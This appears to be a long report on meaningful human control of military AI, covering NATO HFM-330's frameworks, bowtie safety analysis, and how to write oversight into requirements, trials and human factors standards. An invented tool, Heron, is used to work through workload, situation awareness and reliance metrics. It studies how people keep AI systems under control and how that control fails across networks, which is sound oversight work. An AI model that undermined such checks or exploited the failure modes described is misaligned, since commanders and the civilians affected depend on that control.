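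Boardman and McNeish cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello's argument that control over design is more stringent than control during use, because it does not assume that an operator who can intervene will understand why the system is misbehaving. This is persuasive when a ministry commissions its own software. But when NATO buys a finished product, the supplier has already made many of the design choices, and the buyer's best opportunity for control is the contract. HFM-330's lifecycle has no separate procurement stage. The *Toolkit of best practices to strengthen human agency across the AI lifecycle*, from the AutoPractices research project at the University of Southern Denmark, has nine stages, including one for procurement and a final one for reviewing, reusing or retiring a system.

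HFM-330 also identified 17 potential methods for ensuring control. According to Nordic Defence Sector, they range from design guidelines to metrics for situation awareness and organisational training. For example, a guideline might lead designers to show the age of each report on the map, a metric could measure whether analysts noticed it, and training could teach them what to do about an old report. The group stressed that no method works everywhere and hoped that its list would lead to further research, so a project cannot treat the methods as proven solutions.

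Van Diggelen, who has chaired NATO groups on the subject, sets out his own approach in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025). A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide their work. In one possible pattern, the launcher detector sends every match to an analyst. In another, the analyst sets limits each morning and sees only the exceptions. A project team can compare the two and decide what the analyst would need in each before anyone builds the display.

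### The holistic bowtie

HFM-330 used a bowtie diagram, taken from safety engineering, to show how all these measures relate. An ordinary bowtie has one unwanted event at its centre. Suppose the event is the approval of a strike on a school bus that staff have mistaken for a launcher. The causes are on the left, and might include a mislabelled image, an outdated position and an exhausted analyst. Preventive barriers, such as requiring a second sensor to confirm the target or limiting shift length, are between the causes and the event. The consequences are on the right, beginning with the deaths of the passengers. Mitigating barriers on that side include a final check before the weapon is released, with authority to abort, and medical help if the abort comes too late.

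The diagram is useful because an assessor can check each barrier and determine whether the barriers fail independently. For example, a second review by the same exhausted analyst adds little protection.

Flemisch and colleagues extend the bowtie by using it to design systems as well as to analyse accidents, and by putting at its centre a critical situation that can turn out well or badly. The idea comes partly from bifurcation theory, the mathematics of points at which a small change sends a system down a very different path. Their model includes decisions not to act, and they note that people can often judge only afterwards whether action or inaction was correct. A bowtie drawn around the mistaken strike leaves out the real launcher that the staff ignored and that later destroyed the crossing. This matters for design because a barrier against one error can make the other more likely. The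 second-sensor rule would protect some school buses but also launchers that only one sensor had seen.

The researchers also put human-machine cooperation at the centre, with the person and the machine each observing, assessing and acting. The two may work at different speeds and have different biases, and the person may be tempted to simply follow the faster machine. The researchers place this cooperation within larger layers: networks of systems, organisations, societies and the global environment. Every layer has physical, cognitive, ethical and legal aspects. A government's recruitment policy could therefore contribute to a missed check, and a court's verdict on a strike could change the rules for the next operation.

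The larger diagram helps a project team notice influences it might otherwise leave out, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular system is acceptable. Flemisch and colleagues concede that nobody can yet calculate the turning points in human-machine systems. A team could fill in every layer without learning which barrier is weakest, so an assessor would probably still want an ordinary bowtie for each serious failure.

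### Is the term too vague for law?

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) raises the concern that MHC is too ambiguous to be a good tool for law or policy and lacks a unifying theory. Some states have made the same complaint. Others have proposed replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate" or "sufficient", and "control" with "judgment", "supervision" or "involvement". These changes may make agreement easier, but they do little to reduce the vagueness, because someone still has to decide how much involvement is sufficient.

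Kwik makes the term more specific by combining the common ground in existing proposals into five facets: awareness, weaponeering (matching a weapon to a target), context control, predictability and accountability. Several of these overlap with HFM-330's six dimensions. Awareness resembles the two kinds of understanding, and context control resembles limits set in advance. But HFM-330 does not include accountability as a dimension, and Kwik's framework has no headings for time or freedom of choice. The researchers agree on much of what control involves, but not enough for a lawyer to treat the two lists as the same test.

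Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, answers the charge of vagueness with a set of operational principles. He starts partly from two conditions in the philosophical literature. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The launcher detector would do badly on this condition if commanders wanted to spare civilian vehicles but its designers had never taught it to distinguish them. The "tracing" condition requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it. The detector would do badly on this one if nobody in the headquarters or the project understood its limits.

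These replies work better for engineering than for law. A project team can define sufficient time for one tool in one headquarters and test whether its analysts have it. A treaty has to cover every system and headquarters, and states that disagree about particular weapons can agree on the word "meaningful" because it leaves their disagreement unresolved. Law also uses other terms without numerical thresholds, such as the proportionality of an attack, but decades of military practice and court decisions have given proportionality some content, and MHC is much newer.

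The term "autonomy" also has problems. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, argues that a system's autonomy always has bounds, just as human rationality does. On this view, it is more useful to ask who set those bounds and whether they still suit the situation than to argue over whether the system is autonomous.

### Supervision or teamwork

Another objection concerns supervisory control, the researchers' term for having a human on the loop. A review by Tsamados and Taddeo, which Boardman and McNeish cite, found that supervisory control dominates the literature on controlling AI in use but is inadequate for complex interactions, particularly with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. A supervisor can catch an error only with some idea of what the correct output would look like. That is feasible when a detector draws a box around a bus, but harder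 when a language model drafts a course of action for a corps, because there may be several good plans and the draft's main fault may be an omission.

Tsamados (2024), using examples from defence and security, concludes that control is better understood as the product of collaboration among human and artificial agents than as exclusive human supervision. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of van Diggelen's research similarly describes supervisory control as burdening the human with being the failsafe, and teamwork as an alternative. In the headquarters, a planner might first state the commander's priorities, then ask the model to criticise the planner's draft and explain where its own plan differs from that draft. Having thought about the problem before seeing the model's answer, the planner would be better able to judge it.

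Flemisch and colleagues compare such cooperation to riding a horse. The rider guides the horse through reins, training and mutual understanding rather than by controlling each muscle, and can give it more or less freedom. The researchers also acknowledge that too much negotiation with a machine uses up the time the machine was meant to save, and that closer cooperation can make people dependent on it.

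Teamwork also makes responsibility harder to assign. If a plan comes out of an hour of exchanges between a planner and a model, it may be hard to tell afterwards where a mistaken assumption came from. The law still holds the people responsible. HFM-330's position is a reasonable compromise because it spreads control over a team and a lifecycle but keeps informed human choice in its definition. The objection from Tsamados and Taddeo is therefore strong against relying on a lone supervisor but weaker against HFM-330's account as a whole.

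### Losing control of a network

The hardest problem for HFM-330's account is that people can control every system in a headquarters and still lose control of the result. Suppose the launcher detector flags a vehicle in an image. The fusion software puts the vehicle on the map, a language model mentions it in the morning summary, and a ranking tool raises its priority because two products now report it. Each tool would do well on all six dimensions, because its operator understands it, has time to check it and can correct it. But the commander sees what look like several independent confirmations, all from a single image.

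Boardman and McNeish warn that interactions between AI systems, people and mixed teams are likely to produce unexpected behaviour, and that people can lose control of a whole network even when each part is under control. Flemisch and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when large numbers of automated trading programs, together with other factors, caused a sudden fall in the stock market, after which regulators introduced additional rules. Trading programs act directly on each other's trades, whereas headquarters software usually waits for people at some stages, but this difference shrinks as staffs remove those stages to save time.

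Boardman and McNeish propose reassessing each system when it joins a network, testing the network as a whole, and monitoring it for unexpected behaviour. An allied headquarters will find this difficult because its tools may belong to different nations, which manage and update them separately. An update to one nation's detector could invalidate a test of the entire chain, and the officer responsible for the ranking tool might never hear about it. It is also unclear what testers should measure. In its summary of the HFM-377 symposium, NATO STO called for robust metrics for evaluating meaningful human control. Boardman and McNeish list the complexity of networks as a subject for further research, along with the rapid reassessment of human control during an operation, which they expect to be challenging but necessary.

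## How can human control be written as requirements and measured?

Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* describes a first attempt to turn meaningful human control into something testers can check. It includes sample requirements that HFM-330 drafted to guide the design and acceptance testing of AI systems. In engineering, a requirement is an unambiguous, testable statement that a product must satisfy before the buyer accepts it. "Operators shall have meaningful control" doesn't qualify, because two testers could watch the same officer at work and disagree about whether she had that control.

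### The sample requirements

HFM-330 wrote at least one requirement for each of its six dimensions of control. For the time dimension, for example, a system containing AI functions "SHALL" provide "sufficient time" for an appropriately trained person to understand the situation and the state of the system, predict what the system will do, decide whether to step in, and do so if needed. Other requirements call for "sufficient functionality" to change the system's behaviour and for the information needed for a "sufficiently accurate" understanding. One of them covers the likely future situation in which the system will act without supervision.

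The group put these phrases in square brackets to show that each project must replace them with its own measurable criteria and acceptance tests. A few requirements have no brackets: users must be able to constrain the system's effects, for example by time, area or type of action, and staff must have suitable environments to train in.

"Appropriately trained" isn't in brackets either, though it needs a definition just as much. If officers fail an acceptance test, the supplier can blame their training, so the project should set the length and content of the course before the test. Like NATO's governability principle, the sample requirements cover only what the technology must make possible. They don't ensure that a headquarters allows enough time for reviews.

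The sample requirements mostly describe conditions for control, such as time and information, and none sets a rate at which people must catch the system's errors. A project could meet all of them and its officers could still approve bad recommendations, so it should add a requirement about results, such as this rate.

An invented tool called Heron, used in the headquarters protecting the river crossing, illustrates how to fill in the brackets. When something threatens the crossing, Heron recommends a course of action, such as moving an air-defence battery, jamming a radio link, sending a drone for a second look or striking a launcher. A staff officer accepts or rejects each recommendation. All figures for Heron below are also invented.

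### Function allocation

The project team must decide what the officer will do before setting a time limit. Function allocation starts with a list of everything the headquarters must do, without assuming who or what will do it. For Heron, the list might include noticing a threat, identifying it, finding out who else is nearby, thinking of responses, estimating their effects, checking them against the law and the rules of engagement, choosing one, ordering it and watching the result.

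The analysts then estimate how quickly and accurately people and software could perform each function, and how much harm a failure would do. Software can compare thousands of combinations of units and routes in seconds, but an officer may know things that no database records, such as that the engineers on the east bank have been awake for thirty hours.

Some functions should go to people however the comparison turns out. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, argue that people must make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. Machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made. In the strictest version of this rule, a machine may not do anything autonomously that influences the outcome of a moral decision. That would rule out Heron,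 because its recommendations are meant to influence the officer's decision. But they also allow software to support these decisions by analysing courses of action or estimating collateral damage. Heron is acceptable on this more lenient reading, as long as the officer actually makes the decision.

Their team design patterns divide the work in several ways. In one, a drone surveys an area by itself until the person watching sees civilians, then that person takes over because continuing to fly low would harm the civilians' privacy. In another, the person forbids low passes over civilians before the flight. A third adds a final human decision at the moment of action. The Heron team might combine these by letting the tool order second looks by drone within limits that the commander sets each morning, and requiring an officer's decision for jamming and strikes.

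The project can also restrict where a system operates. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun that crews switch to autonomous mode only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. A similar rule could stop Heron from recommending strikes near a town.

Next, the analysts check whether a person can do the job they have created. An allocation that looks sensible for each function can still leave someone watching a reliable tool for eight hours and having to react within seconds when it fails. The US Department of Defense's human engineering standard, *MIL-STD-46855A* (2011), requires the analysts to compare the duration of each task with the time available, look for tasks that coincide, and consider the effects of long periods of continuous work. For critical tasks, they must also list the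 information the operator needs and, separately, the information the operator has. For Heron's first display, comparing the two lists might show that the officer needs to know where civilians are but can see only military units. The team would then change the display or the allocation and repeat the analysis.

After this work, a first draft of Heron's requirements might look like this:

| Subject | Draft requirement | Acceptance test |
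|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Officers can compare at least three different kinds of response, including waiting, and add their own | Officers add a response during a timed exercise |
| Influence | Officers can exclude areas, targets and periods, with effect within one minute | Testers look for later recommendations that break an exclusion |
| Time | At 12 recommendations an hour, officers finish 95% of reviews within 15 minutes | A simulated shift with realistic bursts of activity |
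| Situation understanding | Officers answer 85% of questions about the situation correctly | Questions at unannounced moments in a simulation |
| System understanding | Officers can give the source and age of the main report behind 90% of recommendations | The same simulation |
| Prediction | Officers correctly predict in 80% of cases whether Heron will cope with given conditions | Predictions before the officers see Heron's output |
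| Result | Officers accept fewer than 5% of serious errors | Errors that testers plant among ordinary recommendations |

### Time and workload

The load on each reviewer is the number of recommendations per hour multiplied by the minutes per review, divided by 60 and by the number of reviewers. If Heron produces 12 recommendations an hour and each review takes four minutes, one officer is busy for 48 minutes of every hour, a load of 0.8. At 20 an hour, the load is 1.33. The officer can finish only 15, so the queue grows by five every hour, and after six hours a new recommendation waits two hours for review. With a second officer, the load falls to 0.67 each.

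Reviews can be late even at a load of 0.8, because threats tend to come in bursts. If recommendations arrive at random and the officer takes them in order, queueing theory gives an average wait of eight minutes before a review begins. About a quarter of the reviews would miss the draft's 15-minute limit, so a single officer would fail the requirement by a wide margin. If two officers shared the 12 recommendations, fewer than 1% would be late. At 20 an hour, two officers would finish about one review in ten late. These estimates assume that the officers do nothing else, which is rarely true in a headquarters.

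The project could instead reduce the number of reviews. If four of the 12 recommendations are second looks by drone, and Heron may order these within the commander's limits, one officer's load falls to 0.53. Cutting each review from four minutes to 2.4 would also bring one officer's load back to 0.8 at 20 recommendations an hour, but the project would still have to show that an officer can find a mistake in that time. Testers should therefore measure review times and the number of errors officers catch in the same trials.

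Load indicates how busy people are, but not how demanding they find the work. For that, researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. Testers average the six ratings, with or without weighting each by its importance to the task.

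NASA-TLX is cheap and works well for comparing two displays, or a day shift with a night shift. It is less suitable as a pass mark because there is no generally accepted score at which work becomes unsafe. People usually fill it in afterwards, when they may have forgotten a difficult ten minutes in an otherwise quiet shift. A low score can also be a bad sign, since an officer who has stopped checking Heron's recommendations will probably find the work easy.

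### Situation awareness

The draft requirements on understanding need a test of what officers know while they work. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), testers stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions whose answers they already know. They might ask the officer which vehicles near the crossing are confirmed launchers, which of those are within range of it, and where they will probably be in half an hour. These questions cover perception, comprehension and projection. Testers could add questions about Heron itself, such as the age of the report behind its last recommendation.

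*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) brings together 14 earlier reviews and identifies 38 tools, including self-ratings, observer ratings and physiological measures. SAGAT and similar questioning techniques had the most extensive evidence of validity, although the reviews also raised concerns about SAGAT's usability. The evidence for most of the tools was limited.

SAGAT's obvious drawback is that it stops the work. Testers can't freeze a live exercise, and a pause gives officers extra time to think. With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), testers instead ask questions while the work continues and time the answers, but this gives a busy officer another task. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compares the two methods, though Endsley developed SAGAT and so has some interest in the result.

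A headquarters is also harder to test than a cockpit because its understanding of a situation is spread over many people and builds up over hours. Writing after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Salmon and colleagues examined the existing techniques for use in command and control in *Situation awareness measurement* and concluded that none was yet valid and reliable for that setting. The 2026 review supports SAGAT, but it covers many fields, so it doesn't show that SAGAT is valid and reliable in command and control.

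Good awareness does not guarantee good decisions either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance. An officer could also reach the 85% threshold for Heron and still get the one question about civilians wrong. It would be better to name a few questions that every officer must answer correctly.

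### Reliance and trust

Suppose the testers show one officer 100 recommendations, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong. She accepts 87 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Depending on the measure, she did either very well or very badly:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | (87 + 2) ÷ 100 | 89% |
| Agreement with Heron | (87 + 8) ÷ 100 | 95% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 3 ÷ 90 | 3% |
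| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |

She scored 89% but caught only 20% of the errors, and she would have scored 90% by accepting everything unread. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported agreement with the AI. Neither figure shows whether people relied on the AI when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. A ministry that accepted Heron on accuracy alone could pay for a human check that caught few errors.

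The headquarters might still be right to keep the officer. She stopped two bad recommendations but also rejected three good ones, so her review is worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good one. It probably does for strikes near a town. But if only 1% of Heron's recommendations were wrong and she behaved the same way, she would reject about 33 good ones for every two errors she caught. A mediocre reviewer therefore becomes harder to justify as the tool improves, even though the tool's remaining errors may be just as deadly.

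These figures also don't show what the officer would have decided without Heron. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people make a decision, see the AI's advice, and then make a final decision. Suppose the officer had initially been right in 70 of the 90 cases where Heron was correct, and in 6 of the 10 where it was wrong. After seeing Heron's advice, she corrected 17 of her 20 mistakes in the first group, which researchers call a relative AI reliance of 85%. In the second group she kept only two of her six right answers, a relative self-reliance of 33%. Heron's advice raised her score from 76 to 89, but it also led her to abandon four correct decisions.

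The two-step method takes time because people must make a decision before seeing the advice. Deciding first can also make them more careful, so the results may look better than they would in a headquarters where officers see the recommendation first. The evidence also comes mostly from outside the military. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

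Researchers often also measure trust by questionnaire. *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experts worked through a 60-minute simulated emergency, then completed a trust scale and gave an interview. The researchers also counted simulated casualties and how often the experts overrode the AI. The casualty count is the most useful of these measures because it shows the results of the decisions. Few overrides could mean that the AI was good or that the experts had stopped paying attention.

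Trust scores are similarly ambiguous. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. A requirement that officers "trust Heron" would therefore be a mistake. Trust questionnaires still help explain why people behaved as they did. If officers reject good recommendations and report low trust, the project may have a training problem rather than a faulty display.

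Measuring reliance also depends on knowing which recommendations are wrong. This is fairly easy when Heron uses yesterday's position for a launcher. It is harder when Heron recommends a course of action, because several may be reasonable and experienced officers may disagree about them. Testers can ask a panel to agree on the errors in advance, but the panel will tend to choose clear ones. The trial would then show how well officers catch obvious errors, but would reveal much less about whether they notice a plan that is merely poor.

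### How many trials are enough?

The draft requires officers to accept fewer than 5% of serious errors. Catching all of the first ten planted errors would be encouraging, but only weak evidence that they meet this requirement, because officers who normally accept 5% of errors would still have about a 60% chance of catching all ten.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, testers need 59 trials without a failure. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. To show a rate below 1%, they need 299 trials without a failure. If the testers plan in advance to allow one failure, they need 93 trials instead of 59 to show a rate below 5%.

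Each trial here is a planted error, and officers need to see ordinary recommendations in between. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, 59 errors require 590 recommendations, or about 49 hours of work at 12 an hour. The 299 errors would take about 250 hours. Testers could save time by planting errors more often, but officers who find a mistake every few minutes will become suspicious of every recommendation, and the test will no longer resemble a normal shift.

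The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. Testing one officer on 59 errors in one morning gives good evidence about that officer but little about her colleagues on the night shift. A better trial would spread the errors across officers, shifts and types of mistake, though testers who want a separate result for the night shift need 59 errors for that shift alone. A strict test also sometimes rejects a good team, because officers who accept only 1% of errors still have about a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 trials.

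Such trials are too expensive to repeat for every change to the software. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes continuing to test the AI by itself and using cheaper substitutes for team trials while designers are still trying out ways for people and the AI to work together. It reserves trials with real participants for systems close to deployment, or for establishing a baseline in a new field. For Heron, the baseline could be the performance of the same staff doing the same work without it, which would be a better starting point for the project's thresholds than round numbers.

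### From one officer to the whole system

Van Diggelen and colleagues evaluate control more broadly, with three measures. The first is experienced control, which they assess through questionnaires and interviews. The second is "moral ability", which is whether people had the expertise, time and awareness to make the right decision and understand its moral implications. The third is a "values evaluation", in which team members say afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

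The researchers tried some of this with eight soldiers in virtual reality. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a simulated town after an explosion, accompanied by unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several said control was important but shouldn't increase their workload by making them approve many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. In response, the researchers added requirements to limit communication and to show the robots' location and activities.

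This was a good way to find requirements that engineers might have missed, and it happened early enough to change the design. It was much too small to show that a finished system is acceptable. Experienced control is the easiest of the three measures to misread, because the officer who accepted eight of Heron's ten errors might well say that she felt fully in control.

Calvert provides a set of principles for deciding what else to write requirements about. Two of them are the tracking and tracing conditions, under which a system must respond to human reasons and its behaviour must be traceable to a responsible person. The other seven are:

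- Distinguish the people close to a system's operation from those who influence it at a distance, such as designers and regulators.
- Examine the whole system, including its parts and how they interact.
- Use meaningful human control both to design a system and to evaluate it.
- Keep improving the system and its users, through deliberate changes from outside and through what they learn in use.
- Involve a broad range of stakeholders.
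- Make the roles of the person and the machine clear.
- Provide redundancy.

Calvert added redundancy because the existing theory of meaningful human control didn't include it. For Heron, this could mean requiring the staff to resume planning without the tool within ten minutes, which testers could check by switching Heron off in the middle of an exercise. The principle on improvement suggests a requirement to repeat the trials after an update. Calvert expects users to become more capable of control as they gain experience, but officers may also check less carefully after six months of good recommendations. The headquarters should therefore occasionally plant errors in training, even if the software hasn't changed.

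The principles contain no thresholds, and Calvert intends them for any autonomous technology, so a project can't use them to determine whether 5% is an acceptable share of missed errors. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, would give that judgment, which is partly moral and political, to a team that might include military users, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and non-governmental organisations, all with a mandate to decide. The team would assess the risks of a particular system in a particular setting, state the values and goals that apply, and then use methods such as simulation to check whether unintentional harm stays below an acceptable level across many situations. If it does, the team could declare the system fit for initial use on that mission, and would repeat the process throughout the system's life.

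This procedure requires someone to defend each number before the operation instead of leaving the whole problem to the officer on duty. It would be slow, and team members might never agree on how much harm is acceptable. Elands and colleagues also acknowledge that no established body exists to judge whether such a team properly represents everyone with a stake in the system.

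## What do military human factors standards cover, and where do they leave AI out?

One draft requirement for Heron, the invented planning tool, was that officers accept fewer than 5% of its serious errors. That limit binds the supplier only if it is in the contract. Instead of writing every requirement from scratch, a defence ministry can cite a human factors standard, a ready-made set of requirements, and adapt it to the project. The main British and American standards date from 2011 to 2021, before language models were in common use.

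### How a standard works in a contract

Process requirements cover the supplier's work. They might oblige Heron's supplier to analyse the officers' tasks, try out early designs with serving officers and report the results. System requirements cover the finished product. They might require the display to show the age of every report. A contract needs both kinds because a supplier can consult officers and still build a bad display. Even if the display is good, a supplier that skipped the analysis will have none to work from when the display has to change.

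The buyer also needs evidence that the supplier has met the requirements. In the United States, a buyer that wants a particular document must list it in the contract's data requirements. *MIL-STD-46855A*, the American standard on human engineering work, suggests several documents, including a test plan and a test report. A buyer that leaves the test report off the list may pay for the tests without ever receiving the report.

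Tailoring means adapting the standard to the project. *MIL-STD-46855A* lets a buyer select sections, paragraphs or even single sentences, so that the contract imposes the essential requirements without unnecessary cost. The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its tailoring rules in the directive part of *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021). Before the outline business case, project staff consider how much human factors integration (HFI) work they need, and they reconsider this when they prepare the tender. They can make further changes with the supplier after awarding the contract, but the ministry has the final say.

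The ministry has good reason to allow this, since it has found that asking for too much leads to "valueless reports" and less useful analysis. But a project manager short of money could also drop the trials with real users, and the contract would still cite the standard. Anyone who wants to know what Heron's supplier promised would have to read the tailored requirements.

### The British and American standards

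Britain's main standard is the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-251, *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems*. The current version, Issue 2, came out on 14 December 2021. Its requirements assume a contract between an "Acquirer", the ministry, and a "Supplier", usually a defence company. The standard also contains generic user and system requirements that projects can copy or adapt.

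In the 2016 edition, the UK Ministry of Defence applied the process requirements to every defence acquisition contract for a system that involves people, whatever the project's size, type or length. They would cover Heron, because officers review its recommendations, and also a data-fusion program that updates the map without anyone's approval, because people use the map.

JSP 912 binds the UK Ministry of Defence's own staff. According to the 2021 directive, human factors integration (HFI) work by suppliers "shall be contracted against" Defence Standard 00-251. If a project team leaves the standard out of a contract, the team has broken ministry policy, but the supplier is not in breach. The ministry updated both parts of JSP 912 in May 2024.

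The guidance part of the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024) divides HFI into six stages: defining the user's need, defining system requirements, assessing tenders, detailed design, test and acceptance, and feedback from service. HFI covers five domains: personnel, training, human factors engineering, safety and health hazards, and organisational and social matters. A decision in one domain often affects another. For example, if the headquarters uses Heron to justify cutting the night shift from four planners to two, that personnel decision also affects training, because the remaining two must be able to plan without Heron when it fails.

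The ministry warns that a commercial product can raise more training and organisational concerns than a similar purpose-built one, which is relevant to AI tools built on commercial models. The ministry also admits that human performance requirements can be hard to specify and measurable criteria hard to define.

The United States has separate standards for process and design. The US Department of Defense issued the current revision of the process standard, MIL-STD-46855A, *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities*, in May 2011 and validated it again in 2016 and December 2020. One clause, the basis for function allocation, requires an analysis of the system's functions to find their "best allocation to personnel, hardware, software, or combinations thereof".

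The US Department of Defense also requires commercial and reused products to meet the standard's human engineering requirements. A supplier therefore can't exempt a commercial AI model because it is already finished. If the supplier can't change the model, it would have to meet the requirements through the display, the operating procedures or limits on use.

The design standard is MIL-STD-1472. Its current version, Revision H of the US Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (2020), has 456 pages of general design criteria. An older edition, *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities*, is detailed enough to require that numbers on certain indicators increase clockwise around a circular dial and from bottom to top on a vertical scale. Such rules are useful because operators under stress don't have to work out which way each new instrument reads.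 An inspector can check compliance in seconds by looking at the dial.

American contractors can also use an industry standard, SAE International's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023). It numbers each "shall" statement separately to make tailoring easier. It covers the work of contractors and subcontractors but leaves the government's duties to other regulations.

Other countries can make an American standard binding through their own rules. Australia's defence aviation safety authority, DASA, requires military aircraft designs to satisfy one of several listed standards, including MIL-STD-1472G. Revision G is the one before the current revision, which shows that a rule naming a particular edition can become outdated.

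### NATO's agreement on aircrew systems

One NATO standardization agreement, STANAG 3994, was meant to establish criteria for applying human engineering to the design, development and evaluation of advanced aircrew systems. It is unclear whether the agreement is still in force. A commercial seller of standards lists the March 2007 edition, NATO's *Application of Human Engineering to Advanced Aircrew Systems* (2007), as current. But STANAG 3994 does not appear among the stand-alone agreements in the list of current standards that NATO (2020) published that November, or in a 2025 copy of the NATO list.

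NATO may have cancelled STANAG 3994 or moved its content into another publication, so a project should check with NATO's standardization staff before citing it. Even if the agreement is still in force, it covers aircrew. A ministry buying software for a headquarters could use its methods, but the agreement wouldn't require it to.

NATO standardizes some displays. Its 2025 list includes STANAG 1472, which is unrelated to the American standard of the same number and covers flight-deck status displays on small ships. The displays must be compatible with night-vision devices. A common standard helps when a helicopter from one navy has to land on another navy's ship at night. A common way of marking unconfirmed AI detections could similarly help when officers from several countries share a map.

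### What changes with AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), acknowledges in a footnote that JSP 912, Defence Standard 00-251 and their technical guides do not specifically address AI. They still apply to AI projects, because JSP 912 covers all defence acquisition, including off-the-shelf products and upgrades. Heron's project team would need an HFI plan, suitably qualified staff and formal acceptance of the human aspects of the design, but it would have to work out for itself what is different about supervising a trained model.

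The team would also have little experience to draw on. Under JSP 912, an early step in HFI is to study earlier or comparable systems, including records of accidents and near misses. Aircraft and radios have decades of these records. Heron's predecessor is probably a group of planners working with a map. Their records might show how people make planning mistakes, but not how people miss mistakes in a machine's plan.

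Much of human factors engineering also relies on equipment behaving in a fixed way. If a radio button does the same thing every time, engineers can list the radio's likely faults and plan the operator's response to each. DASA's rules, for example, cover the workload on personnel when an aircraft system isn't operating as intended. But when the launcher detector labels a school bus as a launcher, no component has failed and no warning light comes on. A photograph from a slightly different angle might have produced the right label. Designers can't list all these errors in advance, so they have to plan for an analyst who doesn't know anything is wrong.

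Requirements are also harder to trace. In the British process, a specific system requirement should trace back to a user requirement, and engineers can then look for the part of the design that meets it. If commanders need to distinguish confirmed launchers from suspected ones, the requirement might specify two symbols, and a programmer can point to the code that draws them. The detector learned to recognise launchers from labelled images, and its answer depends on a very large number of numerical settings at once, so there is no comparable piece of code to point to. The project can still specify the share of launchers the detector must find, but the evidence has to come from test images, and the result may not hold in conditions those images don't cover.

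Design criteria such as those in MIL-STD-1472 work best when designers decide in advance what a screen will show and where. A language model composes a new answer each time. If two officers ask about enemy launchers, one might get a table and the other a paragraph, with different launchers listed first. Both answers could meet every rule on letter size and contrast even if one omits the nearest launcher. This variation also complicates task analysis, because the information an officer has depends partly on how they worded the question.

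Acceptance tests also go out of date sooner. In the British process, a system enters service after the project has shown that people and equipment work together under operational conditions. A month later, the supplier might retrain the model or the headquarters might connect a new sensor. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate if the enemy starts using decoys. In each case, the officers on duty would be working with a system or conditions that the original test did not cover.

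The existing standards contain partial remedies. The British process includes feedback from service, and one clause of MIL-STD-46855A requires analyses to "remain current with the design effort". But a supplier may regard design as finished on delivery and retraining as routine maintenance. A buyer can prevent a dispute over this by listing in the contract the changes that require a new analysis and another trial with users. For Heron, the list might include retraining, a new data source and a different threshold for showing recommendations.

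A general process standard requires the supplier to study the users, set measurable targets and test against them, whatever the technology. A competent specialist who followed that process would discover that officers were accepting Heron's errors, which is a good reason to keep the existing standards. But the result depends heavily on the specialist. A project team that has never bought an AI tool may not think to ask for a trial with planted errors, and a supplier bidding for a fixed-price contract has little reason to suggest one. A short AI supplement to the existing standards would make such omissions less likely. It would also save each ministry from inventing its own definition of a significant model update.

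### Human Readiness Levels

The US Department of Defense has adopted a scale for tracking whether a system is ready for the people who will use it, according to *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, 1 August 2025). The scale, HFES 400-2021, comes from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body. It is a counterpart to Technology Readiness Levels, which NASA created in the 1970s to measure how far a technology has progressed from basic research to a finished product. Chris DeLuca, the department's director of specialty engineering, said the department had previously been unable to quantify the maturity of human systems integration in its programmes.

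The scale has nine levels:

| Levels | What the project should have done |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Studied the relevant human abilities and limits, developed concepts that take account of them, and set requirements for human performance |
| 4 to 6 | Tested parts of the task, evaluated prototypes in simulations relevant to the mission, and demonstrated a mature design in a realistic simulation or the real environment |
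| 7 to 9 | Tested the system with representative users in its operational environment, approved the completed system, and used it successfully in operations while monitoring how people and system perform together |

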